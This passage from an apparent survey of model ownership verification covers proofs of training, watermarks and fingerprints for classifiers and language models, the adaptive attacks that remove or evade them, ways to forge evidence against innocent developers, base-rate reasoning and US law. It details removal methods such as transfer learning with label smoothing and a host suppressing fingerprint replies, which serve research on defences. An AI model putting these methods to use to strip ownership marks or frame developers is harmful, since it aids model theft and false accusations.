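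The developer needs a lot of computing resources to produce the proof, because it has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. A single processor can manage this only by handling one layer at a time.

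In 2023 Garg and colleagues developed proofs of training for logistic regression. Kaizen, published in 2024, extended such proofs to neural networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* explains that each Kaizen proof covers one training step and also confirms that the previous proof was valid. The last proof is therefore enough to verify the whole run, and it stays the same size however long the run is. But in *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put Kaizen's proving time at about 15 minutes per step for a small image network. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years to prove.

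In 2025 researchers extended training proofs to much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's other weights fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers each step in full, including the update to the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model came from a public starting point, a declared training program and a committed dataset.

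| System | What it proves | Size | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Training of logistic regression | 1,024 features | 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 examples |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Every training step | 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA, 2025 | Every LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | Every LoRA step, in one certificate | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
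| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | A finished model's score on chosen text | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds per test |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only a rough guide. VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps. Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take one and a half to three days, which a company might accept in an important dispute. If the same factor applied to a three-month pre-training run, the proof would take 250 years on the same equipment.

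*zkLLMPoT* is fast because its proof does not cover the training. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. This can confirm a claim about a model's abilities, but it is not evidence of ownership, because a thief could commit to stolen weights and produce a valid proof too.

Even a complete proof of training shows only that the calculation was correct, not that the data was honestly obtained. A company that distils Claude or GPT does train its student model, so it could produce a valid training log or cryptographic proof without forging anything. The proof helps more against a charge of copying weights, like the one against Pangu, because a developer who can show that training began from random numbers has a strong defence. To answer a charge of distillation, the developer would also have to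 let an auditor search the committed data for the accuser's logged answers. Zero-knowledge methods could keep the rest of the data private, but a simple search would miss answers that the developer had paraphrased before training.

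## Do ownership proofs survive a thief who knows how they work?

Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning are weak tests of a watermark, because a thief can read the paper describing the watermark and attack its weakest step. Research on adversarial examples shows that weak tests can be misleading.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). By then, researchers had accepted that a defence needs testing against attacks designed for it. Almost no published defences came with such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13, using only well-known tools. The developers of 12 defences accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

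Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others relied on one kind of search and missed a weakness it could not find. For instance, one defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network, so a tiny change to a picture makes the result jump. Most attacks follow the slope of the output towards a mistake, and the jumps leave no useful slope. But the pictures that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can find them by other means. No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

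Ownership tests have an advantage over these defences because a thief needs the key to check whether altering a stolen model has removed the watermark. Someone attacking a classifier can see at once whether an altered picture fools it.

### How to test an ownership proof

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) advises researchers to build an adaptive attack only after the defence is complete. That advice and later studies of watermarks suggest the following procedure:

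1. Publish everything except the keys, including the code and the method of choosing secret inputs.
2. State what the thief has: how much data and computing power, whether the data has labels, and whether the thief can see the weights.
3. Set the threshold for a match in advance, using models known to be unmarked.
4. Attack every step of verification. A thief might change the weights, refuse the judge's query, alter the answer, or learn from evidence disclosed in an earlier dispute.
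5. Try several settings for both the watermark and the attack, combine attacks, and report the worst result for the owner. If nine attacks fail and the tenth works, an average hides the one the thief will use.
6. Plot how much of the watermark each attack removes against how much usefulness the model loses.
7. Compare the cost of the attack with the cost of training a similar model honestly.

Researchers who propose attacks can reasonably assume a less informed thief, because an attack that succeeds with less knowledge is more serious. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023), for example, assumes a thief who knows neither how the owner inserted the mark nor how to read it. Testing a defence only against such a thief, however, makes the test easy.

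A single score can understate how much usefulness a model has lost. A classifier with 1,000 classes can stop recognising one of them entirely and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Hwang and colleagues re-evaluated a watermark for French text in 2026 and found that a published figure labelled "perplexity" was the model's average uncertainty about the next token. In their own test, that figure rose only from 2.15 to 3.08, while the true perplexity rose sixfold.

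### Eleven watermarks for image classifiers

*How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 watermarks against 29 removal methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The watermarks included Uchida's message in the weights, the trigger set of Adi and colleagues, the entangled watermark and DAWN. Three others used different trigger sets, two used adversarial examples, and two stored a message in the weights or internal activity.

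| Type of attack | Methods | Examples | Thief's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter each picture before classifying it | 7 | Blurring, compression | None |
| Change the weights | 15 | Fine-tuning, pruning, overwriting | A third of the training images |
| Train a new network on the model's answers | 7 | Retraining, Knockoff Nets | All the training images, or unrelated ones |

An attack succeeded if the copy lost at most five percentage points of accuracy and matched too little of the secret message to reach a threshold. The original papers gave no method for setting this threshold, so Lukas and colleagues estimated it from 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models, using 100 random keys and allowing a false positive rate of 5%. For Adi's trigger set on CIFAR-10, the threshold was about 15 matches in 100. That threshold is far too lenient for an accusation, but it favours the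 watermark in this test, because a watermark that can't reach it can't reach a stricter one either.

The owner and the thief could also choose their own settings. The researchers assumed that the owner chose the settings that held up best against the thief's best response, so a watermark did not fail just because it was poorly tuned.

The table shows where five of the attacks removed four of the watermarks.

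| Attack | Trigger set | Entangled watermark | Message in weights | DAWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the weights far from their old values, then fine-tune | Both | CIFAR-10 | Neither | ImageNet |
| Shift the weights against their average, then fine-tune | CIFAR-10 | Neither | Both | Neither |
| Retrain from scratch on the answers | Both | Neither | Both | ImageNet |
| Retrain with another architecture | Both | CIFAR-10 | Both | ImageNet |
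| Transfer learning | Both | Both | Both | ImageNet |

In the second attack, the thief uses knowledge of Uchida's method from the paper. The method reads each bit from the sign of a sum, so reversing the sign of every weight would flip the whole message. Because that would also ruin the classifier, the attack moves the weights only part of the way toward their reversed values and repairs the damage by fine-tuning. It was the only attack on the weights that removed this message.

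None of the 11 watermarks withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, removing a watermark lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for the entangled watermark and by at most two for the others.

Transfer learning was the most effective single attack. The thief takes a network already trained on other pictures and continues training it on the victim model's answers. The paper states that this removes every watermark on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results show that DAWN survived. The only single attack that removed DAWN there was designed for it and averages the answers to several versions of each picture. Transfer learning followed by label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, removed all 11 watermarks on both collections, so a thief wouldn't need to know which watermark the owner had chosen.

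As *RIGA* (2019) had already pointed out, a watermark that exists only in the weights can't protect against such copying.

The thief still needs suitable pictures. Knockoff Nets, which used unrelated photographs, left almost all the watermarks in place on CIFAR-10 and produced a poor classifier on ImageNet. Transfer learning needed about 5,000 relevant images for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for honest training. The $10 excludes the cost of training the starting network, which somebody else paid. A saving of $33 would motivate few thefts, but the same relative saving would matter more for an expensive model, if it still holds at that size.

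### A host who controls the service

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) consider a thief who holds a language model's weights and sells access to the model. The thief can inspect every query and change every answer. They assume the thief knows the verification method but not its random choices, and has no other model of equal quality, because a thief with such a model would have no reason to steal this one.

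They tested ten schemes on Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They measured usefulness as average accuracy on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and TriviaQA (short facts). They measured the attack's damage to usefulness on unmarked models, to separate it from the watermark's. The table gives the share of the owner's secret queries that the host evaded. The lenient check accepts a secret reply that appears later in the answer or only partly matches.

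| Scheme | Evidence | Evaded, main result | Evaded, lenient check | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Memorised reply | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | Memorised reply | 100% | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | Memorised reply | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Memorised reply | 100% | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | Memorised reply | 100% | 90% | About 10% |
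| EditMF | Invented facts | 94% | 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | Very little |
| ProFLingo | Optimised query | 100% | – | Very little |
| RoFL | Optimised query | 100% | – | None |
| MergePrint | Optimised query | 100% | – | None |
| Domain-specific watermark | Choice of words | 65% | – | 8% |

Perinucleus is the method of plausible replies that Nasery had helped develop earlier the same year.

Each attack exploits an assumption in the test. Schemes with memorised replies rely on the host passing on the model's most likely answer, but a host can make the model avoid its most likely opening words. If the owner looks for the secret word anywhere in the answer, the host can compare several possible answers and suppress the word that keeps recurring. In one test of Instructional Fingerprinting, the owner still found 62% of the secret replies under the simplest attack, but only 12.5% when the host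 suppressed recurring words.

Secret replies also tend to stand out inside the model, which these schemes assume they won't. The model usually assigns a much higher probability to a memorised reply than to an ordinary one. The host can therefore interfere only where the probability is suspiciously high and leave most customers' answers alone. An owner could train the replies less thoroughly, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase them more easily.

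Schemes with optimised queries rely on the host answering every query. These queries look like gibberish, and a small language model could distinguish them almost perfectly from real users' questions, so the host can refuse to answer them.

The domain-specific watermark relies on its pattern staying within one subject, here health. But when Nasery and colleagues had the model continue from common English words, about 35% of the texts carried a detectable watermark. This let them estimate which words the watermark favoured and make the model use those words less.

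The evasion rates measure the share of individual queries that an attack evades, but an owner may need only a few matches to prove ownership. Evading 95% of Chain & Hash's 128 queries still leaves about six matching replies. If an independent model had a one-in-256 chance of matching each query, six or more matches would occur about once in 80,000 tests. The evidence from the domain-specific watermark was even stronger. After the attack, about 35 of 100 answers had p-values below 0.01, when chance would produce one. If the answers were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be below $10^{-40}$. The attack therefore did not defeat that watermark, at least for an owner who can send many queries. If an attack leaves no matching replies, the owner has no evidence to combine.

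Some of the damage to customers also doesn't show up in the averages. Performance fell most on TriviaQA, because its answers are short and a changed opening can spoil the whole answer. The study covers chatbots, not models that use tools or write long reasoning traces.

A thief may also combine several stolen models. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) considers this attack when each model has a different secret watermark and the thief knows none of the triggers. This is a plausible weakness, because the other models were not trained to give one model's secret reply.

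### The defenders' replies

Defenders have tried to fix these weaknesses with encrypted tests, more keys and more natural queries. In iSeal, the system with a secret encoder, the judge uses a new passage for each dispute, so erasing a disclosed query doesn't remove the rest of the watermark. Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal passed every test on 12 language models against more than ten attacks, while earlier methods sometimes failed completely.

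iSeal's error-correcting code can repair only limited damage. With 20 extra symbols, for example, it can correct up to ten wrong symbols at unknown positions, but it can't help if the host recognises the coded query and refuses to answer. The security argument also treats the encoder as linear for simplicity, although someone who sees enough inputs and outputs of a linear encoder can work it out by solving equations. A real encoder need not be linear, but the argument is less reassuring than a proof for the encoder actually used.

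Having more keys helps if some leak. Wu and colleagues gave a thief half the secret questions for their multiple-choice fingerprint. Fine-tuning eventually removed every planned answer to the leaked questions, but the questions that had not leaked still gave stronger evidence in versions that spread the signal over more parts. Adding keys can also make them easier to detect. In a model with 4,096 Perinucleus pairs, Nasery and colleagues found that some of the secret reply words appeared unusually often in ordinary text, which could help a host identify and suppress them.

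Natural-looking queries are harder to filter. Cui and colleagues use triggers that mix languages, and their threat model includes a host who blocks suspicious inputs. But they still check whether the answer begins with the secret reply, which is the easiest check for a host to defeat by changing the answer. *SIF* (2026), a fingerprint for models that process images and text, assumes a stronger thief who can monitor inputs, substitute answers and modify the weights.

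Sun and colleagues ask ordinary questions and look for structures of meaning in the answers, so a thief has no fixed reply to suppress. They assume the thief may know the general design and edit the answers, but doesn't know the private templates, the test questions or the detector's settings. The owner can reasonably rely on keeping the templates and questions secret. Relying on secret settings is harder to justify unless the owner chooses them at random, because a thief may be able to guess sensible values.

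Some schemes can be defeated even by a thief who doesn't know how they work. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two passes of ordinary fine-tuning erased Chain & Hash entirely.

Fingerprints based on a model's internal computations have survived recent adaptive tests better. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested an attacker who knew the whole method and fine-tuned the model to look unrelated to the original while still predicting text well. The similarity score fell almost to −1, the lowest possible, on the attacker's own test inputs, but stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout on the owner's private inputs. The attacker trained only a small add-on to the model, so changing all the weights or using many more test inputs might work better.

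*SELF* (2025) tested two attacks on a fingerprint taken from a language model's weights, one that moved the fingerprint away from the original and one that moved it towards an unrelated model's. Both attacks damaged the model considerably but changed the fingerprint only a little. A judge can use such fingerprint tests, however, only with access to the suspect model's weights or internal activity.

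### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

Adi and colleagues argued in 2018 that a thief can't quickly remove a strong trigger set if nobody can train an accurate model in much less time than the owner needed. Pretrained networks weaken this assumption, because a thief can start from one instead of from random weights.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that a watermark in a model's answers cannot reliably survive an attacker who can judge the quality of an answer and make small changes that often preserve that quality. The attacker starts with a marked text, makes one small change after another, and keeps only those that leave the text good enough. After enough steps, the result depends very little on the starting text and is close to a random choice among good answers. A useful detector rarely flags unmarked text, so it will probably not flag this result either.

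*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) adds the conditions that the changes must be able to lead from any sufficiently good answer to any other and must not trap the process in a regular cycle. Aiming for median quality also roughly halves the attacker's highest achievable success rate. Even if the conditions hold, a host might have to make and check many changes for every customer's answer. The theorem therefore rules out a watermark that can survive every such attack, but not one that takes too much computation to remove.

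Marks in the weights are outside this theorem. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, prove a positive result under different assumptions. The last layer of a language model can have a bias for each token, a number added to the token's logit. The owner adds a secret random number $\Delta_i$ to each bias. If the original biases are $b_i^*$ and the suspect's are $b_i$, the owner calculates

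$$\text{score} = \sum_i \Delta_i\,(b_i-b_i^*)$$

The score is large for an unaltered copy, because every term is a square, and tends to be small for biases unrelated to the key, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The owner can also estimate the score from about 300 tokens of text by adding the secret number for each different token that appears.

The thief doesn't know in which direction the owner moved the biases. With a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, a random step of length 1 moves the biases only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any particular direction, so cancelling the watermark with a random step would take a change about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the owner's. For 32,000 tokens, that is roughly 180 times. The full theorem gives nearly the same factor. In experiments with two OPT models from Meta, the strongest attack cut detection to 50% only when the quality score had fallen to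 0 out of 100.

The proof assumes that the marked biases are the thief's best guess at the original ones. That assumption fails if the thief can find the unmarked model. It also fails if the original had no output biases, as in LLaMA, because the thief can then set them all back to zero. The proof for detecting the watermark from text also assumes that the thief changes only these biases and that the text is varied enough. Christ and colleagues argue that a thief who can remove the watermark in other ways could also learn how to change the biases, but they leave a formal proof to later work.

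The guarantee in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) covers only changes to the weights up to a fixed total size. It excludes some easy attacks, such as reordering the neurons, so an owner would have to restore the order before relying on it.

### When protections interfere with each other

An owner may want to protect a model against more than theft. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 models to see whether ownership tests work alongside adversarial training and differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible models $Q$, the training method $A$ must satisfy

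$$P[A(D)\in Q] \le e^{\varepsilon}P[A(D')\in Q]+\delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. The usual method limits each example's effect on the weights and adds noise. This conflicts with using a trigger set, which requires the model to memorise a few unusual examples.

| Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret labels given, watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
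| Secret labels given, with differential privacy | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Secret labels given, with adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Accuracy on adversarial examples, no watermark | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Accuracy on adversarial examples, with watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |

Szyller and Asokan counted a conflict whenever the share of secret labels a model reproduced fell by more than 30 percentage points. By that rule, differential privacy conflicted with the watermark on all three datasets. The watermark would still be convincing on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, because with random labels and ten classes, 30 matches out of 100 would occur by chance less than once in ten million tests. On CIFAR-10 there were only 12 matches, close to the ten expected by chance. That model was also only 38% accurate, which makes it a poor example of a model worth stealing.

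Applying differential privacy only to the ordinary training data raised the matches to 97% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. Strictly speaking, the whole model no longer has the same privacy guarantee, but an owner might accept this because the trigger images contain nobody's private data.

When watermarking was combined with adversarial training, the watermark survived but the model became easier to fool. Exempting the trigger set from adversarial training helped only slightly. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) describes a possible solution, which is to make the watermark from adversarial examples with larger changes than the training covers.

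Dataset inference still gave confident results under both protections, although an earlier experiment found that a thief can evade it through adversarial training. The results probably differ because here the owner applied the protection to the original model, so the test could be trained on that model's distances, whereas the thief in the earlier experiment changed the copy afterwards.

Adversarial training almost completely erased another kind of mark, radioactive data, which consists of faint changes to training images. A company that buys marked images may erase the mark without meaning to if it trains its model adversarially for safety, so the seller has to tell customers which training methods will destroy the mark.

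## Can an honest developer be made to look like a thief?

Either the suspect or the accuser can cheat in an ownership test. Asokan pointed out in 2025 that research had concentrated on dishonest suspects, and judged that robustness against false accusations "needs improvement". A test can also wrongly implicate an honest developer when nobody has cheated, because models resemble one another for innocent reasons.

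### Evidence that fits every model

Liu and colleagues build false evidence from adversarial examples, because those made for one classifier often fool independent ones too. An honest owner needs images to which only the owner's model and its copies give a planned wrong answer. A cheat looks for images to which every model gives it:

1. The accuser trains a classifier $F_0$, and several more, $F_1$ to $F_m$, to stand in for models that other people may build one day.
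2. The accuser takes an image, picks a wrong label $y$, and adjusts the pixels so that the altered image $x'$ lowers

$$L(F_0(x'), y) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(F_j(x'), y)$$

where $L$ is the loss. No pixel may change by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels, so the picture stays recognisable.

3. The accuser prepares 100 such images, seals them in a commitment together with the labels and $F_0$, and obtains a timestamp.
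4. When another developer releases a model for the same task, the accuser takes the evidence to a judge.

All the judge's checks pass. Both models give the planned labels, the evidence matches the commitment, and the timestamp is older than the suspect model. The timestamp doesn't protect the developer, because this accuser never needed to see the suspect model. The binomial threshold doesn't either, because it assumes that the accuser drew labels at random for images that were already fixed.

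Liu and colleagues tried this against six ownership tests. In the table, the accuser and the accused used different architectures and different training data. Each cell shows the share of planned answers that the innocent model gave and, in brackets, the share the judge required. The required share is midway between typical results for independent models and for known copies.

| Ownership test | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes | Amazon's face analysis |
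|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set of Adi and colleagues | 94% (29%) | 73% (24%) | 68% (42%) |
| Entangled watermark | 69% (33%) | 88% (38%) | 68% (3%) |
| Trigger images disguised as ordinary ones | 94% (62%) | 73% (65%) | 68% (56%) |
| DAWN | 69% (39%) | 88% (43%) | 68% (26%) |
| Conferrable examples | 94% (58%) | 73% (30%) | 68% (29%) |
| Dataset inference (scaled score) | 100% (81%) | 100% (70%) | 100% (14%) |

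Every false claim succeeded, and the accuser did not need a good model. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75% accuracy could falsely claim ownership of a model with 86%. Once the stand-in models were ready, preparing the images took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The Amazon column is the least convincing, although it involves a real commercial service. The task has only two labels, so 68 matches in 100 are less remarkable than they would be with ten labels. The 3% threshold is meaningless because known copies matched the entangled watermark less often than independent models did. Liu and colleagues report that only the disguised trigger images resisted the attack under the strictest threshold, which was the lowest score of any known copy. By their own figures, DAWN also resisted in the CIFAR-10 test above, where the innocent model reached 69%, below the 76% it needed.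 The attack also requires data like the suspect's, so models built on rare or private data may be protected.

Some fingerprints compare two models' full outputs instead of looking for wrong labels. To attack these, *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes images abnormally easy, so that every competent classifier answers correctly with great confidence and their outputs look alike. With a fingerprint called ModelDiff, this cut the average distance between the accuser's dog-breed classifier and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for genuine copies. With another fingerprint, Zest, independent models also moved closer but stayed further away than the average copy.

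Even a test that reads the weights can make an honest developer look like a thief if the accuser supplies some of the input. *SELF* reports that an accuser can choose tokens that raise HuRef's similarity score for unrelated language models.

### A second mark in somebody else's model

In a false claim, the accuser targets a model that nobody stole. In an ambiguity attack, someone who has another developer's model produces a second mark in it, so that both parties can show evidence of ownership. The attacker can train the new mark into the model or find one without changing the model.

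The second way can be easy with Uchida's watermark, where the sign of a weighted sum gives each bit. In the earlier example, the secret row (1, 1, −2) gave −0.1, so the bit was 0. A thief who wants a 1 can claim that the secret row was (−1, −1, 2), which gives 0.1 and looks just as random. By doing this for every bit that needs flipping, the thief can "find" any message without changing the weights.

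*Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) reports forging weight marks and trigger sets that were detected 100% of the time, using little computation and none of the original training data. After the network was fine-tuned for another task, the forged trigger images did slightly better than the real ones. The paper proposed "passports", secret data that special layers need for the network to work well. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) describes how an attacker can replace those layers and obtain working substitute passports. The attack used less than 10% of the training data and reduced performance by less than 2%.

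A timestamp settles this kind of dispute if the owner registered the model and its mark before releasing it. It doesn't expose a false claim, because the cheat's date really is earlier.

### Making evidence harder to rig

The simplest remedy is for the judge to choose the evidence. For a trigger set, the judge must choose it before the owner trains the model, so owners have to register every model even though few models will ever be disputed. iSeal works this way, using a registration authority. Fingerprints are more convenient because the judge can generate them when a dispute arises. The remedy does not work for DAWN, whose trigger set consists of customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where a cheat can doctor the training data in advance.

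A public rule can replace the judge only if the accuser cannot manipulate its results. DAWN computes its wrong labels from a keyed hash, but the attack still worked because DAWN hashed only a coarse description of each image. More than 88% of the dishonest accuser's altered images therefore kept their labels. Hashing the exact image would not be enough to stop the attack. With ten classes, the accuser could make trivial changes to an image until the hash gave the label that the models already output, which takes about ten tries.

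One hash over the whole set, as in Chain & Hash, stops the cheat from fixing the labels one at a time. But computing a hash takes little work, so the threshold must be too high for a cheat who tries billions of sets to reach by luck. Getting 29 matches in 100 by luck takes about ten million tries, while getting 60 takes more than $10^{33}$.

The judge can also train several independent models and reject any evidence that incriminates all of them, but this remedy too is impractical for large language models. An accuser might also use repeated disputes to copy the judge's models, then craft evidence that incriminates other models but not those. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting disputes or charging for them.

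Honest developers could protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut false matches from 94% to 32.5%, which is still above the 29% that the judge required for Adi's trigger set. It also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times slower. It seems unfair to expect innocent developers to accept these drawbacks.

*FIT-Print* changes what the evidence has to show. The owner registers a target of 256 bits, such as a tiny black-and-white logo, and alters a set of images until the model's responses spell it out. In one version, the judge gives the model each image with and without its alteration. A bit is 1 if the two outputs $a$ and $b$ are similar enough,

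$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} \ge \cos\frac{\pi}{8} \approx 0.92,$$

and −1 otherwise. The judge accepts up to 80 wrong bits, which random bits would achieve less than once in a billion times.

Shao and colleagues' method recognised every copy they tested and raised no false alarms in 144 tests on independent models. IPGuard wrongly flagged independent models in 30.6% of the same tests. However, the 144 tests used variants of only four original networks, and even 144 unrelated tests without an error would be consistent with a false alarm rate of 2%. When Shao and colleagues tried to frame independent models by adding them to the search, those models still did not produce the logo.

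The cheat that Shao and colleagues considered followed the owner's procedure, which penalises large alterations. A cheat who ignored the procedure could leave the image unchanged for every 1 in the logo and substitute a completely different picture for every −1. Almost any classifier's outputs would then match the logo, so the judge has to limit the size of the alterations. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to random images, not to images that a cheat has designed, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof against false claims. The method also needs a trusted registry, which does not yet exist.

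*SELF* removes the accuser's choice of inputs altogether by computing its fingerprint from the attention weights alone, though this requires white-box access.

### Resemblance without copying

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seokhyun, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage, another Korean start-up, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government project that required models built from scratch. Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals inside each layer, and found a similarity of 96.8% in places, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The next day, Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 officials and industry figures in a live-streamed session, Digital Today reports. Ko apologised on 3 January.

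Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains the mistake. Ko had used cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists whose numbers are all positive and about the same size. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have opposite patterns but a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting each list's average first gives the correlation, which is −1. For Solar and GLM, the correlation was about 0.01. It was 0.02 between GLM and Microsoft's unrelated Phi model, and 1.00 between GLM and a model that its developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM. The cosine similarity between Phi and GLM was 0.99, so testing one unrelated model as a control would have exposed the problem. Too few controls also weakened the case against Pangu.

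Other resemblances are real but still innocent, and they affect the tests differently:

| Innocent cause | Comparison of weights | Secret inputs with random labels | Similarity of answers | Traces of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text that contains the accuser's outputs | No effect | No effect, unless the secrets leaked | Rises | A text watermark may appear |
| The same open base model | Shows a real relationship | No effect, unless the base carries the mark | Rises | Both models show traces of the base's data |
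| The same training data | Little effect | No effect | Rises | Dataset inference may report theft |

If two companies each fine-tune the same Qwen model, a weight test will correctly show that their models are related, even though neither company copied the other. The judge should therefore check whether both models came from the same base model, and compare the changes each company made to it.

Shared training data is hardest to rule out as the reason two models are similar when the judge sees only their answers. Nikolić and colleagues call for diverse and representative control models. If the accused and the accuser trained on the same public data, some of the control models should be trained on it too. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises tests based on simple thresholds or trained classifiers because they do not guarantee a limit on errors. Its method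 returns a set of possible source models that, at a chosen confidence level, includes every truly related model. The guarantee only limits omissions, so the set may also include unrelated models, and being in it does not prove copying.

A chatbot that names the wrong maker is the weakest evidence of theft and the easiest to put in a screenshot. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* asked 190 models short questions about their identity in eight languages, with no instructions about who they were. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Claude models sometimes answered that they were Qwen or DeepSeek, and how often Claude Opus 4.8 did so depended on which cloud company was running it.

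Errors are more informative when a model keeps giving the same wrong name. When three versions of Kimi K2 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95–100% of the time. This fits Anthropic's accusation of distillation, but a model could also pick up the name from Claude's answers on the web. The errors are therefore a reason to check account records, but they don't prove distillation on their own.

### How likely is it that a flagged model is a copy?

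Even an honest test with a low error rate can accuse more innocent developers than thieves. Suppose 1 in 100 suspect models is a copy, and a test catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 suspects, 100 are copies and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 independent models. The probability that a flagged model is a copy is therefore

$$\frac{90}{90+99} \approx 48\%.$$

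The probability that a positive result is correct depends heavily on how the accuser found the suspect. If only 1 in 1,000 suspects is a copy, the probability falls to 8%. If account records had already put the chance of copying at 50%, the same result would raise it to 99%. The false alarm rate matters just as much. Shao and colleagues measured a rate of 30.6% for IPGuard. At that rate, if 1 in 100 suspects is a copy, a positive result would mean only a 3% chance of copying, even if the test caught every copy.

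A second test with the same error rates would flag 81 of the 90 copies and about one of the 99 independent models, which raises the probability that a flagged model is a copy from 48% to about 99%. This holds only if the two tests are wrong for unrelated reasons. If an independent model was flagged the first time because it shares training data with the accuser's model, another comparison of answers will probably flag it again. A comparison of weights, or an inspection of the training record, is less likely to repeat the mistake.

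## What does the law protect, and what evidence would a court need?

To win a lawsuit, an owner who proves that a model is a copy must also show that the copying broke the law. American courts have no established body of law on copied models, so owners have to rely on laws written for books, inventions, business secrets, contracts and computer break-ins. The table shows roughly how these laws apply to models.

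| Legal ground | What the owner must show | Stolen files | Breached open licence | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A human author, and copying of the protected work | Covers code, uncertain for weights | Covers code, uncertain for weights | Probably not |
| Patent | Use of every element of a valid patent claim | Only if the model uses a patented method | Only if the licence does not allow that use | Only if the student uses a patented method |
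| Trade secret | A valuable, well-guarded secret that someone took or used improperly | Yes | No, the weights are public | Disputed |
| Contract | An agreement, a breach and a loss | Only against someone bound by an agreement | Yes, if the licence is binding | Yes on paper, but enforcement is doubtful |
| Computer misuse | Access without authorisation | Yes, if the thief broke in | No | Doubtful, stronger if the user evaded a ban |

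### Copyright and patents

Copyright requires a human author. Engineers write the training code and are its authors, but an automatic calculation produces the weights. An owner can argue that people chose the architecture, data and settings, but an opponent can reply that nobody chose the individual numbers. US courts have not settled whether copyright protects the weights. EU law raises a similar difficulty because it protects only an author's own intellectual creation.

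Even if copyright covers a model's weights, it does not cover what the model does, because US law excludes methods and ideas. A student model that starts from random weights copies only the teacher's behaviour. Claiming copyright in the teacher's answers is also hard. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that purely machine-generated material gets no protection, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign their customers whatever rights they have in the answers.

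Uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights also affects open models. Xu and colleagues describe companies that make small changes to a model released for non-commercial use and then sell it. The developer can sue for infringement if copyright covers the weights, but otherwise has to show that the licence is a binding contract.

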